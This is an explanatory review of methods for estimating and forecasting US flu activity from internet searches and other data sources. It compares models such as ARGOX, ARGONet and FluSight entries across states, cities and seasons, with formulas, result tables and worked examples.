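Yang and colleagues report no similar test for the states, where enrichment and noisier official figures make the assumptions less plausible. *COVID-19 and Influenza Joint Forecasts Using Internet Search Information* (2022) describes a later model that forecasts both diseases. It uses the same assumptions as ARGOX and treats a state's different sources of information as independent for both.

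### Would ARGOX work as well in real time?

The state results are retrospective, and nearly all the official figures behind them had already gone through their revisions.

Live estimates would have to start from a first-published figure. If that figure were half a point too high in the one-state example, the persistence estimate would also be half a point too high, but the pooled estimate would be only 0.14 points too high, or 0.27 with shrinkage. The example leaves out the input for the previous week's change, which would probably add to the error. Even so, revisions should usually harm ARGOX less than persistence, so ARGOX's relative MSE might be no worse in real time even if its absolute errors grew. ARGO's relative MSE for the nation improved slightly when its developers repeated their test with first-published figures.

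They also reran ARGO with national search data downloaded on 25 different days in April 2015. The estimates varied between downloads, but ARGO was still more accurate on average than the alternatives. However, national search data varies much less between downloads than a small state's does. Repeating the check with state data would require only several downloads of the same searches, not old official figures.

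## How much can a state's estimate gain from data on other states?

A regional average weights states only by population. Flu activity in South Carolina may follow activity in Georgia much more closely than activity in Kentucky, but a model given only the average for Region 4 can't use that difference. Several models therefore take data on other states or regions as separate inputs and are designed to identify which of them are informative.

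### Estimating a state from 36 others

*Improved state-level influenza nowcasting in the United States*, by Lu and colleagues, builds two models for each of 37 states. The first is ARGO, refitted to the state's own searches, its past %ILI, and weekly reports from athenahealth, a company that provides electronic health records to doctors. Each week ARGO keeps only the ten search and health-record series that have correlated best with the state's %ILI.

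The second model, Net, adds the flu figures of the other 36 states:

$$\hat{y}_{s,t} = \mu + \sum_{j=1}^{52}\alpha_j\,y_{s,t-j} + \sum_{i \neq s}\sum_{k=0}^{3}\gamma_{i,k}\,y_{i,t-k}$$

Here $y_{s,t}$ is the %ILI of state $s$ in week $t$. Net has 196 predictors for 104 weeks of data, so it needs an L1 penalty. The terms with $k = 0$ are the other states' figures for the current week, which CDC has not yet published, so Net uses ARGO's estimates instead. If searches rise in Georgia, Net can therefore raise its estimate for South Carolina before either state's clinics have reported. However, Net's coefficients appear to be fit to official figures and then applied to these noisier estimates, for which they are too large.

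From September 2014 to May 2017, Net had a lower root mean squared error (RMSE) than ARGO in half of the states and a higher RMSE, by a similar margin, in the other half. The researchers therefore combined the two in a third model, ARGONet. Each week, ARGONet uses the estimate from whichever model had the lower RMSE over the last $K$ weeks, where $K$ is 1, 2 or 3. The researchers chose $K$ for each state using two earlier years of estimates and then kept it fixed. ARGONet had a lower RMSE than ARGO in 29 of the 37 states (78%). In the other eight, its RMSE exceeded ARGO's by less than Net's did.

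Three weeks is a short record for choosing between models. Suppose that in some state ARGO's typical error is 0.6 percentage points and Net's is 0.5, and that all errors are independent and normally distributed. The rule would pick Net, the better model, only 56% of the time with $K = 1$ and 61% with $K = 3$. Its MSE would be about 0.30 with $K = 1$ and 0.29 with $K = 3$, compared with 0.25 for always using Net. A plain average of the two estimates would have an MSE of 0.15, or 0.23 if the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.5. Switching can beat the better model only if errors persist, so that a model that did well last week will probably do well this week.

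They apparently did persist. Net was more accurate than ARGO in only about half of the states, so in at least ten or so of the 29, ARGONet improved on ARGO by sometimes switching to a model that was worse overall. ARGONet's main advantage was consistency. In individual states and seasons, it came first less often than either ARGO or Net, but came first or second much more often.

### Is ARGOX better at borrowing?

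Yang and colleagues compared ARGOX with ARGONet in the same 37 states.

| | ARGOX, MSE | ARGONet, MSE | ARGOX, correlation | ARGONet, correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014–2017 | 0.269 | 0.418 | 0.919 | 0.912 |
| 2014–15 season | 0.406 | 0.467 | 0.914 | 0.912 |
| 2015–16 season | 0.163 | 0.528 | 0.836 | 0.808 |
| 2016–17 season | 0.339 | 0.544 | 0.890 | 0.858 |

ARGOX's MSE was 36% lower than ARGONet's overall, but the gap ranged from 13% in 2014–15 to 69% in 2015–16. The 69% gap is odd because the 2015–16 season was mild, and ARGOX's error fell by more than half while ARGONet's rose. A few states with very large errors may be responsible. Lu and colleagues reported RMSE, so the figures must have been squared before averaging, which gives those states much more weight. If four states have an RMSE of 0.4 and a fifth has 1.5, the fifth accounts for 78% of the average MSE.

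Yang and colleagues took ARGONet's results from the published paper instead of rerunning the model, so the official figures may come from different revisions. Lu and colleagues also had no 2016–17 data for three of the states. The comparison favors ARGONet in one respect, because it used health records and ARGOX did not. But Yang and colleagues designed ARGOX later and could see how ARGONet had done in these same seasons.

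I would expect none of this to reverse the result.

ARGOX is probably more accurate than ARGONet, but the comparison doesn't show whether it makes better use of other states' data. Yang and colleagues attribute its advantage to its use of several geographic levels and of one covariance matrix for all the connected states. A simpler explanation is that ARGOX estimates only the change since last week's official figure, while ARGO and Net, the two models combined in ARGONet, estimate the whole level. Yang and colleagues found that ARGONet had a higher MSE than the persistence baseline in a large proportion of states. In 2015–16, its average MSE across all 51 places was about twice persistence's 0.257. Because persistence can beat ARGONet without using any data from other states, ARGOX's lead may owe little to such data.

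### Training models for several places together

Net borrows other states' flu levels. A model can instead borrow what other places reveal about the relation between searches and illness. Zou, Lampos and Cox (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning Improves Disease Models from Web Search*, did this for the HHS regions with a Gaussian process, which estimates %ILI mainly from past weeks with similar searches. It measures the similarity of two weeks with search data $x$ and $x'$ as

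$$k(x, x') = \sigma^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ and $\ell$ are constants fitted to the data. The multi-task version trains all the regions together and multiplies this by a learned similarity between regions $j$ and $j'$:

$$k_M = K_c(j, j') \times k(x, x')$$

Suppose two weeks have a search similarity of 0.8. If they come from regions with a similarity of 0.9, the product is 0.72, and one region's week strongly influences the other's estimate. If the regions have a similarity of 0.2, the product is only 0.16.

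The table shows the MAE over four seasons, 2012–13 to 2015–16. The models used searches but no recent %ILI.

| Years of training data | Regions, trained separately | Regions, trained together | Nation, trained alone | Nation, trained with regions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.335 | 0.330 | 0.253 | 0.245 |
| 3 | 0.382 | 0.369 | 0.286 | 0.268 |
| 2 | 0.424 | 0.398 | 0.351 | 0.323 |
| 1 | 0.535 | 0.467 | 0.513 | 0.437 |

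With one year of data, training the models together reduced the MAE by 12.7% for the regions and 14.8% for the nation. With five years, the reductions were 1.5% and 3.2%, and neither was statistically significant. ARGO and related models train on two years of data, and with that amount the regional reduction was 6%. They also use last week's %ILI, which may leave less to gain from joint training.

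Joint training helped far more when official reports were missing. Zou and colleagues randomly deleted 90% of the weeks from one year of training data in five of the ten regions. In those regions, the MAE of the separate models rose from 0.502 to 0.686, while that of the joint model rose only from 0.460 to 0.482. When the deleted weeks formed one continuous block, the MAE was 0.906 for the separate models and 0.505 for the joint model. A state that has only just begun to publish %ILI has a similar gap in its records.

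Data from distant places can also help. Adding five years of US data to one year of English data reduced the MAE for England by 40%. Flu levels in Ohio are of little use for estimating this week's flu in Leeds, but people in both places search in similar ways when they are ill. Zou and colleagues did not test single states, but noisy data have much the same effect as a short record, so small states might gain more than the regions did, provided that their residents search like people elsewhere.

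A later forecasting model, *Flusion* (2024), combines data from different sources as well as different places. It uses related series that go back further to supplement a flu series that has a short history.

### One neural network for many places

Aiken and colleagues tried a more flexible method in *Towards the Use of Neural Networks for Influenza Prediction* (2019), a preprint of a paper they published in 2021. They trained a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a neural network that reads a series week by week and keeps a running summary $h_t$ of it:

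$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\,h_{t-1} + z_t\,\tilde{h}_t$$

Here $\tilde{h}_t$ is a candidate summary that includes the newest data, and the gate $z_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old summary to replace. One network covered 37 states at once, and another covered 159 cities.

The GRU had lower errors than the best existing data-driven methods only for predictions more than two weeks ahead, so it offered no advantage for a nowcast. This is plausible because last week's flu activity predicts this week's well but next month's poorly, and the usual shape of an epidemic matters more at that longer range. Adding current search data improved the other machine learning methods but not the GRU. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pooling, because the GRU differs from its competitors in much more than the number of places it learns from.

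### Which places resemble each other?

A model could need less data if the forecaster decided in advance which places to link, such as those that share a border or many commuters. *Combining digital data streams and epidemic networks for real time outbreak detection* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2025) tested this on COVID-19 in 305 hospital referral regions, areas whose patients tend to go to the same hospitals for specialist care. The task was to detect the start of a wave rather than estimate its level.

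For each region, the researchers calculated the growth rate of a series such as cases or symptom searches. They then compared the regions' past growth rates using a method that can stretch or shift one series in time to match another. They linked each region to its three closest matches to form a learned network, and averaged growth rates across these links. They also averaged growth rates across networks based on mobility data, commuting and distance.

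The learned network raised the share of waves detected, often by 10–20%, with the false alarm rate fixed at 5%. The other three networks tended to lower it, and the one based on distance did worst. Only about 10–30% of neighbours in the learned network were in the same state, compared with around 40% in the other networks. Madison and Milwaukee, less than 100 miles apart in Wisconsin, were in different clusters.

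The comparison may make the learned network look better than it is. It is unclear whether Lyu and colleagues learned the links only from waves that preceded the test waves. If they did not, the network had an advantage that a commuter map could not have. COVID-19 in 2021 and 2022 also spread under policies that differed from state to state, so links learned from it may not apply to flu.

### Neighbours or the national average?

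Lyu and colleagues support their argument with a finding that, for flu, data from neighbouring areas are no more useful than the national average. *Does Spatial Information Improve Influenza Forecasting?* (Thivierge, Rumack and Townes, 2024) reported this after forecasting %ILI in all 50 states two weeks beyond the latest figure, without search data. The basic model used a state's last three values. Other versions added whether %ILI had risen, fallen or stayed flat over the last two weeks in each bordering state, in the nation, or both.

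Over four seasons, from 2015–16 to 2018–19, adding either neighbouring states' data or the national average slightly improved linear and quantile regressions on average. Neither improved Poisson regressions, which model the number of ILI visits. The two additions helped by similar amounts, and Thivierge and colleagues conclude that proximity was not the reason for the gain. Neighbours' data therefore had some value, but added little that the national average could not provide.

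Correlations show how this can happen even if neighbouring states resemble each other. Suppose a state's weekly changes have a correlation of 0.7 with a neighbour's and 0.8 with the nation's, and the neighbour's also have a correlation of 0.8 with the nation's. Alone, the neighbour explains 49% of the variation in the state's changes. Once a model has the national figure, what matters is the partial correlation:

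$$r_{sn \mid u} = \frac{r_{sn} - r_{su}\,r_{nu}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{su}^2)(1 - r_{nu}^2)}} = \frac{0.7 - 0.64}{0.36} \approx 0.17$$

where $s$ is the state, $n$ the neighbour and $u$ the nation. The square of this is 0.03, so the neighbour explains only 3% of what the nation leaves unexplained. If the correlation between the two states were 0.9, it would explain about half.

The test's design also put neighbours' data at a disadvantage. It treated a 0.1-point rise in a neighbour's %ILI the same as a 3-point rise. Tennessee's eight neighbours add 16 coefficients to its model, while the national average adds two. A better design might get more out of the same data. And because the models didn't include search data, the study can't show whether this week's searches in a neighbouring state would improve a nowcast. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *SPATIALEPIBENCH*, note that the field has lacked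 a standard benchmark for such questions, and that many evaluations do not reflect how forecasters work in real time.

### When borrowing does harm

The clearest failure in Thivierge and colleagues' study was a model that used one set of coefficients for every state and was less accurate than persistence. A likely reason is that it pulled all states towards the same level. Suppose the model forecasts each state's flu activity as 0.2 percentage points plus 0.9 times its latest figure. A state that is steady at 0.5% gets a forecast of 0.65%, and one that is steady at 5% gets 4.7%. Zou and colleagues' model mostly avoids this problem by learning how similar the places are.

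Even flexible borrowing does not help every state. Thivierge and colleagues found that data from elsewhere consistently improved the interval forecasts for Idaho but consistently increased the errors for Nebraska. The states that gained were scattered across the country, so a forecaster could not have identified them by location. Past seasons are a better guide, but they can still mislead. Lu and colleagues warn that flu activity in two neighbouring states can move together for several seasons and then diverge, leaving the model to rely on relationships that no longer hold.

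Smaller areas do not necessarily gain more either. Yang, Olson and Shaman (2016), in *Forecasting Influenza Outbreaks in Boroughs and Neighborhoods of New York City*, found that including links between places in the model improved forecasts at the borough scale, where epidemics were highly synchronous, but not at the neighbourhood scale. Neighbourhood data are presumably too noisy for a model to estimate the links reliably.

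Data from other states are most likely to help a state whose own record is short, noisy or interrupted, as long as the model can learn how much weight to give each source. If a state has several years of good data and last week's official figure, adding other states' data will probably improve its estimate by a few percent, and a poorly chosen state can easily worsen it by more than that. The national average is safer to add first because it needs few coefficients and does not depend on any single neighbour. Data from a particular state are worth adding only if they improve on the estimates made with that average in seasons not used to fit the model.

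## Are local estimates from searches still worth making?

A city could avoid the noise in its own data by using the forecast for its state. Suppose the state's forecast has an error variance of $v_S$, the city's own forecast has a larger one, $v_C$, and flu activity in the city differs from the state's by an average squared amount $b^2$. If the state forecast's errors are unrelated to that difference, the city's own forecast is the better one for the city whenever

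$$v_C < v_S + b^2$$

If $v_S$ is 0.2 and the typical difference is 1 percentage point, the city's forecast can have almost six times the state's error variance and still be the better choice. Local forecasts can therefore be worth making even though they are less accurate than forecasts for larger places.

### Local forecasts from emergency department data

Kim and colleagues tested this without using searches. They forecast the percentage of emergency department visits due to flu in 173 health service areas, which are groups of counties that share hospitals, over three seasons from 2022–23 to 2024–25. For each area, they used the same machine learning model to make one forecast from the area's own data and another from its state's data, then compared both with the area's actual percentage.

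They scored the forecasts with the weighted interval score, which FluSight also uses. It builds on a penalty for each interval in a forecast. If an interval from $l$ to $u$ should contain the outcome with probability $1-\alpha$, and the outcome lies a distance $d$ outside it, the penalty is

$$(u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,d$$

with $d$ equal to 0 when the outcome is inside. A 95% interval from 2% to 5% has a penalty of 3 if the outcome is 4%, and 43 if it is 6%. The full score is a weighted average of these penalties over several intervals and the error of the middle estimate, so lower is better.

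| Weeks ahead | Areas where the local forecast was better | Average reduction in score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 98.8% | 39.2% |
| 2 | 90.8% | 19.6% |
| 3 | 78.6% | 11.4% |
| 4 | 69.4% | 6.5% |

One week ahead, the local forecasts' 95% intervals contained the outcome 91% of the time, compared with 59% for the state forecasts.

Much of the advantage of local data at one week probably comes from starting at the right level. If flu accounts for 4% of emergency visits in a state but 8% in one of its cities, a state forecast of 4.5% for next week is far too low for the city, even if it gets the trend right. Local data also did better when Kim and colleagues used a baseline that makes only flat forecasts, which contain little information apart from the level. Four weeks ahead, the current level is a poorer guide, and the advantage is much smaller.

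A health department could get some of this benefit with less work by adding the current difference between city and state flu levels to the state forecast. Kim and colleagues mention such corrections but did not test them. The correction would not help much where the local epidemic's timing differs from the state's, and some local peaks came more than five weeks before or after the state peak. Some were also up to 2.8 times higher or lower.

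The gains were largest in urban areas that make up a small share of their state's population, and in states with many metropolitan areas. Houston and Dallas can have quite different epidemics, and a forecast for Texas averages them.

Kim and colleagues left out every area with fewer than 250,000 people because the data there were often too noisy. So the result supports local forecasts for cities and large suburbs, but it doesn't show whether a rural health department should prefer its own data to the state's.

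### What searches added in Boston

Searches have had a fairly thorough test in one city. Lu, Hou and colleagues (2018), in *Accurate Influenza Monitoring and Forecasting Using Novel Internet Data Streams*, estimated the percentage of emergency department visits in Greater Boston that were for flu-like illness. (Lu later worked on ARGONet, the state model.) The city's health commission published the figure for each week by the following Friday. The researchers had four other sources:

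- Google searches in the Boston media market
- electronic health records from athenahealth, for Massachusetts as a whole because figures for Boston were not available
- reports from volunteers in a program called Flu Near You, about 300 a week
- tweets from within 25 miles of the city

They fitted versions of ARGO, which combines the past year's official figures with other data. The table covers September 2012 to May 2016.

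| Data used | RMSE | MSE relative to persistence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last week's figure (persistence) | 0.266 | 1.00 |
| Past year's figures | 0.303 | 1.30 |
| Past year's figures and volunteer reports | 0.299 | 1.26 |
| Past year's figures and searches | 0.206 | 0.60 |
| Past year's figures and health records | 0.195 | 0.54 |
| Past year's figures and all three | 0.165 | 0.38 |
| Combination of seven models | 0.151 | 0.32 |

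Searches were nearly as useful as health records, and volunteer reports added almost nothing. Tweets were available only from April 2015. In 2015–16, the estimate based on them had about twice the RMSE of persistence, although unlike persistence, it did not use past official figures.

Searches may still improve estimates for a city that already has health records. Lu and colleagues repeatedly resampled the test weeks and divided each model's MSE by that of the best combination. This ratio averaged 1.91 for a model with health records, 2.16 for one with searches, and 1.51 for one with both. Adding searches to the records therefore reduced the MSE by about a fifth. This estimate is uncertain, because the 95% intervals ran from 1.14 to 3.01 for records alone and from 1.25 to 1.77 for both.

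ARGO's MSE was 28% lower with all three sources than with records alone, and 27% lower in 2016–17, a season the researchers had set aside for a final test. Most of the improvement probably came from searches, since the volunteer reports were so weak, but some may have come from the different penalty used in the larger model.

Nearly all of the net gain from 2012 to 2016 came from the severe 2012–13 season, when the additional data reduced the RMSE from 0.306 to 0.199. In 2015–16, the additional data raised it from 0.133 to 0.168, partly because the health records tracked flu better by then and left less for searches to improve.

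Boston is also an easier case than most cities. Its media market has several million people, yet the researchers had to discard 83 of their 133 queries because more than a quarter of each query's values were zeros. A smaller city would have fewer usable queries, and few would be as reliable as Boston's.

### Searches beside fast hospital data

In Boston, the search data and health records were both ready on the Monday after each week ended, so searches helped as a second measurement of that week rather than an earlier one. The same is now largely true wherever emergency departments report quickly. On Wednesday, May 27, 2026, CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Emergency Department Visit Percentages* (2026) already included visits up to the previous Saturday. A search nowcast made on Sunday, May 24, would have come about three days earlier.

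An invented example shows how much a second measurement can add. Suppose estimating this week's official figure from last week's gives an error variance of 0.25, and estimating it from searches gives 0.5. Emergency department data may also be available. If all the errors are independent and the sources are weighted to minimize the variance, the combined estimates have the following variances.

| Emergency department data | Without searches | With searches | Reduction |
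| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.250 | 0.167 | 33% |
| Error variance of 0.10 | 0.071 | 0.063 | 13% |
| Error variance of 0.02 | 0.019 | 0.018 | 4% |

The searches are equally good in all three rows, but they add much less when the model also has a better source. Most published tests of search nowcasts correspond to the first row, because they compare a model with searches to one that has only past official figures. Djorno and colleagues' test on hospital admissions, for example, shows that processed searches improve on a model with only past admissions, but it doesn't measure what they would add to a model with current emergency visits.

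### Hospitalization forecasts with searches

In *Improved forecasts of influenza-associated hospitalization rates with Google Search Trends*, Kandula, Pei and Shaman (2019) separated the value of searches from the value of correcting for late reports. They used national hospitalization rates from a CDC network of about 250 hospitals in 13 states. The first published rates were usually too low. In one week of the 2013–14 season, the rate for adults aged 18 to 49 was first published as 1.1 per 100,000 and eventually rose to 2.4.

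Their forecasts came from a simulation of how flu spreads, which they adjusted every week to fit the latest rates. They ran it with three versions of the data:

- the rates as CDC had published them at the time
- the same rates, with the two latest weeks corrected by a model that had learned how rates are usually revised
- the corrected rates plus a nowcast for the following week, based on 280 search terms

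They scored each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to outcomes close to the true one, meaning within 10% for a rate and within one week for the date of the peak. The table gives the average scores for 2014–15 to 2016–17, converted back into probabilities.

| Data | Average log score | Equivalent probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published rates | −2.62 | 7.3% |
| Corrected rates | −2.36 | 9.4% |
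| Corrected rates and search nowcast | −2.17 | 11.4% |

Correcting the late reports improved the score by 0.26, and the nowcast improved it by another 0.19. The nowcast used a time-series projection of past rates as well as searches, so searches account for only part of the 0.19. Kandula and colleagues did not test a nowcast with the projection alone.

The nowcast mainly improved forecasts for the next two weeks. The score rose by 0.93 for forecasts two weeks ahead and by 0.20 for one week ahead, but hardly changed for three and four weeks ahead or for the size and date of the peak. However, the average percentage errors fell by about a fifth at three and four weeks as well.

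The test used some information that would not have been available at the time. The researchers chose the search terms using rates from the test seasons and trained the correction for late reports partly on later seasons. The live forecasts they submitted in 2017–18 scored similarly, which suggests that hindsight did not account for the overall accuracy, though this is weaker evidence about the searches themselves.

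All of these results are national. Kandula and colleagues expected state forecasts to depend more on corrections and nowcasts, because the first published rates were even less complete for individual states. But the states with the most to gain would also have the worst training data, because a search model trained on incomplete rates learns to produce estimates that are too low.

Health agencies can correct for late reports without search data, using only a record of past revisions. Schienle (2026) describes a German system that did this for doctor consultations and hospital admissions during the 2024–25 season. Its nowcasts were generally good, though some were too high in early January because of the Christmas break. Adding search data might not have fixed this, because holidays change how clinics report and probably how people search.

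Delphi, the Carnegie Mellon group, came closest to comparing the sources directly in its summary of the 2024–25 season. It tried adding emergency department visits, Google searches for symptoms, and wastewater measurements to a model of flu admissions. Emergency visits improved the model's score the most, as one would expect, because a person who goes to an emergency department with flu is much closer to being admitted to hospital than a person who searches for "fever". The ranking doesn't rule out a further gain from using searches and emergency visits together.

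### The 2025–26 forecasts

In 2025–26, 34 teams used 53 models to submit forecasts of hospital admissions to FluSight. According to CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026), 39 of the models submitted enough forecasts to be scored. These were compared with a baseline that repeats the previous week's admissions, and only 12 consistently beat it in every state, in Washington DC and for the nation. The combined forecast that CDC uses in its public messages was one of the 12 and ranked seventh overall.

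Even the combined forecast performed poorly when admissions changed quickly. Its intervals missed the steep rise in late December and the fall in mid-January. An extra, current measurement would be most valuable in those weeks, and searches could in principle provide one. The evaluation doesn't show whether they did, because CDC grouped the models by method, not by the data they used.

The winning model came from Google, as Shamsi (2026) reported in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations*. The public information doesn't establish whether Google used its own search data. Google Research (2026) described the forecasts in April as the product of Empirical Research Assistance, an AI system that helps scientists write forecasting software. The description doesn't mention searches or list the model's inputs, so Google's success isn't evidence for or against using searches.

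An earlier test of the same system weakly suggests that outside data can matter. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), the system rebuilt eight existing models for COVID-19 admissions, and six of the new versions were more accurate than the originals. The other two did worse, possibly because they lacked outside data that the originals had used.

There is another reason to keep some search-based models even if they rarely win. Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, found that no type of model was consistently the best over ten seasons and that combined forecasts did better overall. Combining forecasts works best when the models make different mistakes. If two models have error variances $v_1$ and $v_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $r$, the plain average of their forecasts has an error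 variance of

$$\frac{v_1 + v_2 + 2r\sqrt{v_1 v_2}}{4}$$

Suppose a team has a model whose errors have a variance of 1. Averaging it with an equally good model reduces the variance only to 0.95 if the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging it with a worse model, whose errors have a variance of 1.5, reduces the variance to 0.81 if the correlation is 0.3.

Most teams use similar data, so their errors are likely to be similar too. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) notes that COVID-19 forecasters relied mainly on cases, hospitalizations and deaths, and that only a few groups added searches, wastewater or data on people's movements. A search-based flu model could therefore be useful in a combined forecast, because its errors may differ from those of the other models. It would still need to be reasonably accurate. In the example, a second model whose errors had a correlation of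 0.3 with the first model's would make the average worse than the first model alone once its error variance exceeded about 2.1.

The tools that health departments are likely to see are built around hospital data. MADMC's *Comparative guide to influenza modeling tools* (2026), from a modelling center at the University of Minnesota, covers three tools, all of which forecast hospital admissions or emergency department visits. Two include some metropolitan areas. Individual teams may still use searches as an input, but the target is no longer the percentage of clinic visits for flu-like illness, which Google Flu Trends and ARGO were designed to estimate.

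CDC opened a more local forecasting website in early October 2026. According to agency figures reported in WSB-TV's *The CDC says it can now predict flu surges earlier than ever* (2026), the site identifies peaks two to three weeks earlier than previous approaches for states, and up to a week and a half earlier for communities. The smaller gain for communities fits the general pattern of accuracy falling as areas get smaller. WSB-TV did not report which data the site uses or how CDC measured the improvement, so we can't yet compare the site with a search-based nowcast.

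### Have flu searches changed since COVID-19?

A nowcast depends on sick people continuing to search in roughly the same way. In *United States Influenza Search Patterns Since the Emergence of COVID-19*, Cai and Sousa-Pinto (2022) compared national searches for the topic of influenza with CDC's data on flu-like illness. The rank correlation fell from 0.902 in the year before the first confirmed US case of COVID-19 to 0.643 in the year after it. The correlation between flu searches and news coverage of flu stayed about the same, at 0.707 and then 0.746.

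They also projected searches for the first pandemic year from the previous four years of data. The actual volume was above the projection's 95% interval in six of the first 13 weeks and inside it for the rest of the year. Searches in individual states followed the projections less closely. The correlation between projected and actual searches was 0.63 for the nation, but only between 0.13 and 0.34 in California, Florida, New York and Texas. In New York, searches fell outside the interval in 21 of the 52 weeks.

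The lower correlation with flu-like illness doesn't necessarily mean that searches had become a worse guide to flu. There was very little flu in the winter of 2020–21, but COVID-19 can cause a fever and a cough, so many patients without flu were counted as having flu-like illness. Even searches that tracked flu perfectly would have diverged from the official figure for flu-like illness that year.

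One unusual year is also weak evidence about the 2026–27 season. In Djorno and colleagues' test, processed searches still improved estimates of flu admissions between 2022 and 2024, despite the rise in zeros, so searches were still related to admissions to some extent.

Some people with flu symptoms may now ask an AI assistant instead of using a search engine. It is unclear whether this has affected flu nowcasts. The Google Trends index measures flu searches as a share of all searches, so it would not change if flu questions and other questions moved to assistants at the same rate. If flu questions moved faster, the index would fall, and a model trained on earlier years would underestimate flu until it was retrained on newer data.

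Small states could have more weeks reported as zero even if the shares stayed the same. With the invented threshold of five used earlier, a group of queries with an expected count of 6 would be reported as zero in about 29% of weeks. If a quarter of all searches moved elsewhere and Google sampled the same fraction of the rest, the expected count would fall to 4.5, and the group would be reported as zero in about 53% of weeks. A national series with an expected count in the hundreds would be almost unaffected.

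### Places without fast hospital data

Searches should help most where no better local data are available. Kim and colleagues note that the percentage of emergency visits due to flu is public for about 70% of health service areas. In the rest, an outside forecaster has to rely on the state's figure or find another source.

Searches may not fill the gap where official local data are missing or unreliable. Boston's search data covered a whole media market, so a small town's searches would be combined with those of the nearest city. If the town is too small for reliable emergency department data, its own searches would probably be too sparse as well. A place with no official figures also has nothing to train a model on. It would have to use a relation between searches and illness learned elsewhere, as Zou and colleagues did for England with US data, and that works only if people in both places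 search alike. Researchers could test this approach in areas that publish emergency department data by withholding the data from the model and then comparing its estimates with them.

Large places can also lose their data. In November 2025, the Johns Hopkins Center for Outbreak Response Innovation (CORI) held a session on building interim national surveillance from state sources. CORI (2026) lists alternatives including reports from state and local health departments, electronic health records, a pharmacy chain's flu index and wastewater. Health department reports are hard to compare because each department publishes different data at different times. Google Trends, by contrast, covers every state with the same method.

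A search model could keep producing estimates during such a gap, though they would become less reliable each week without official figures to correct them. Google Flu Trends ran for years without that correction, and its estimates drifted far from the truth. A gap of a few weeks is much less risky if someone has kept the model running and trained it on recent data before the official figures stop. Covering such gaps may be the best reason for a state to maintain a search nowcast that improves its ordinary weekly estimate by only a few percent.
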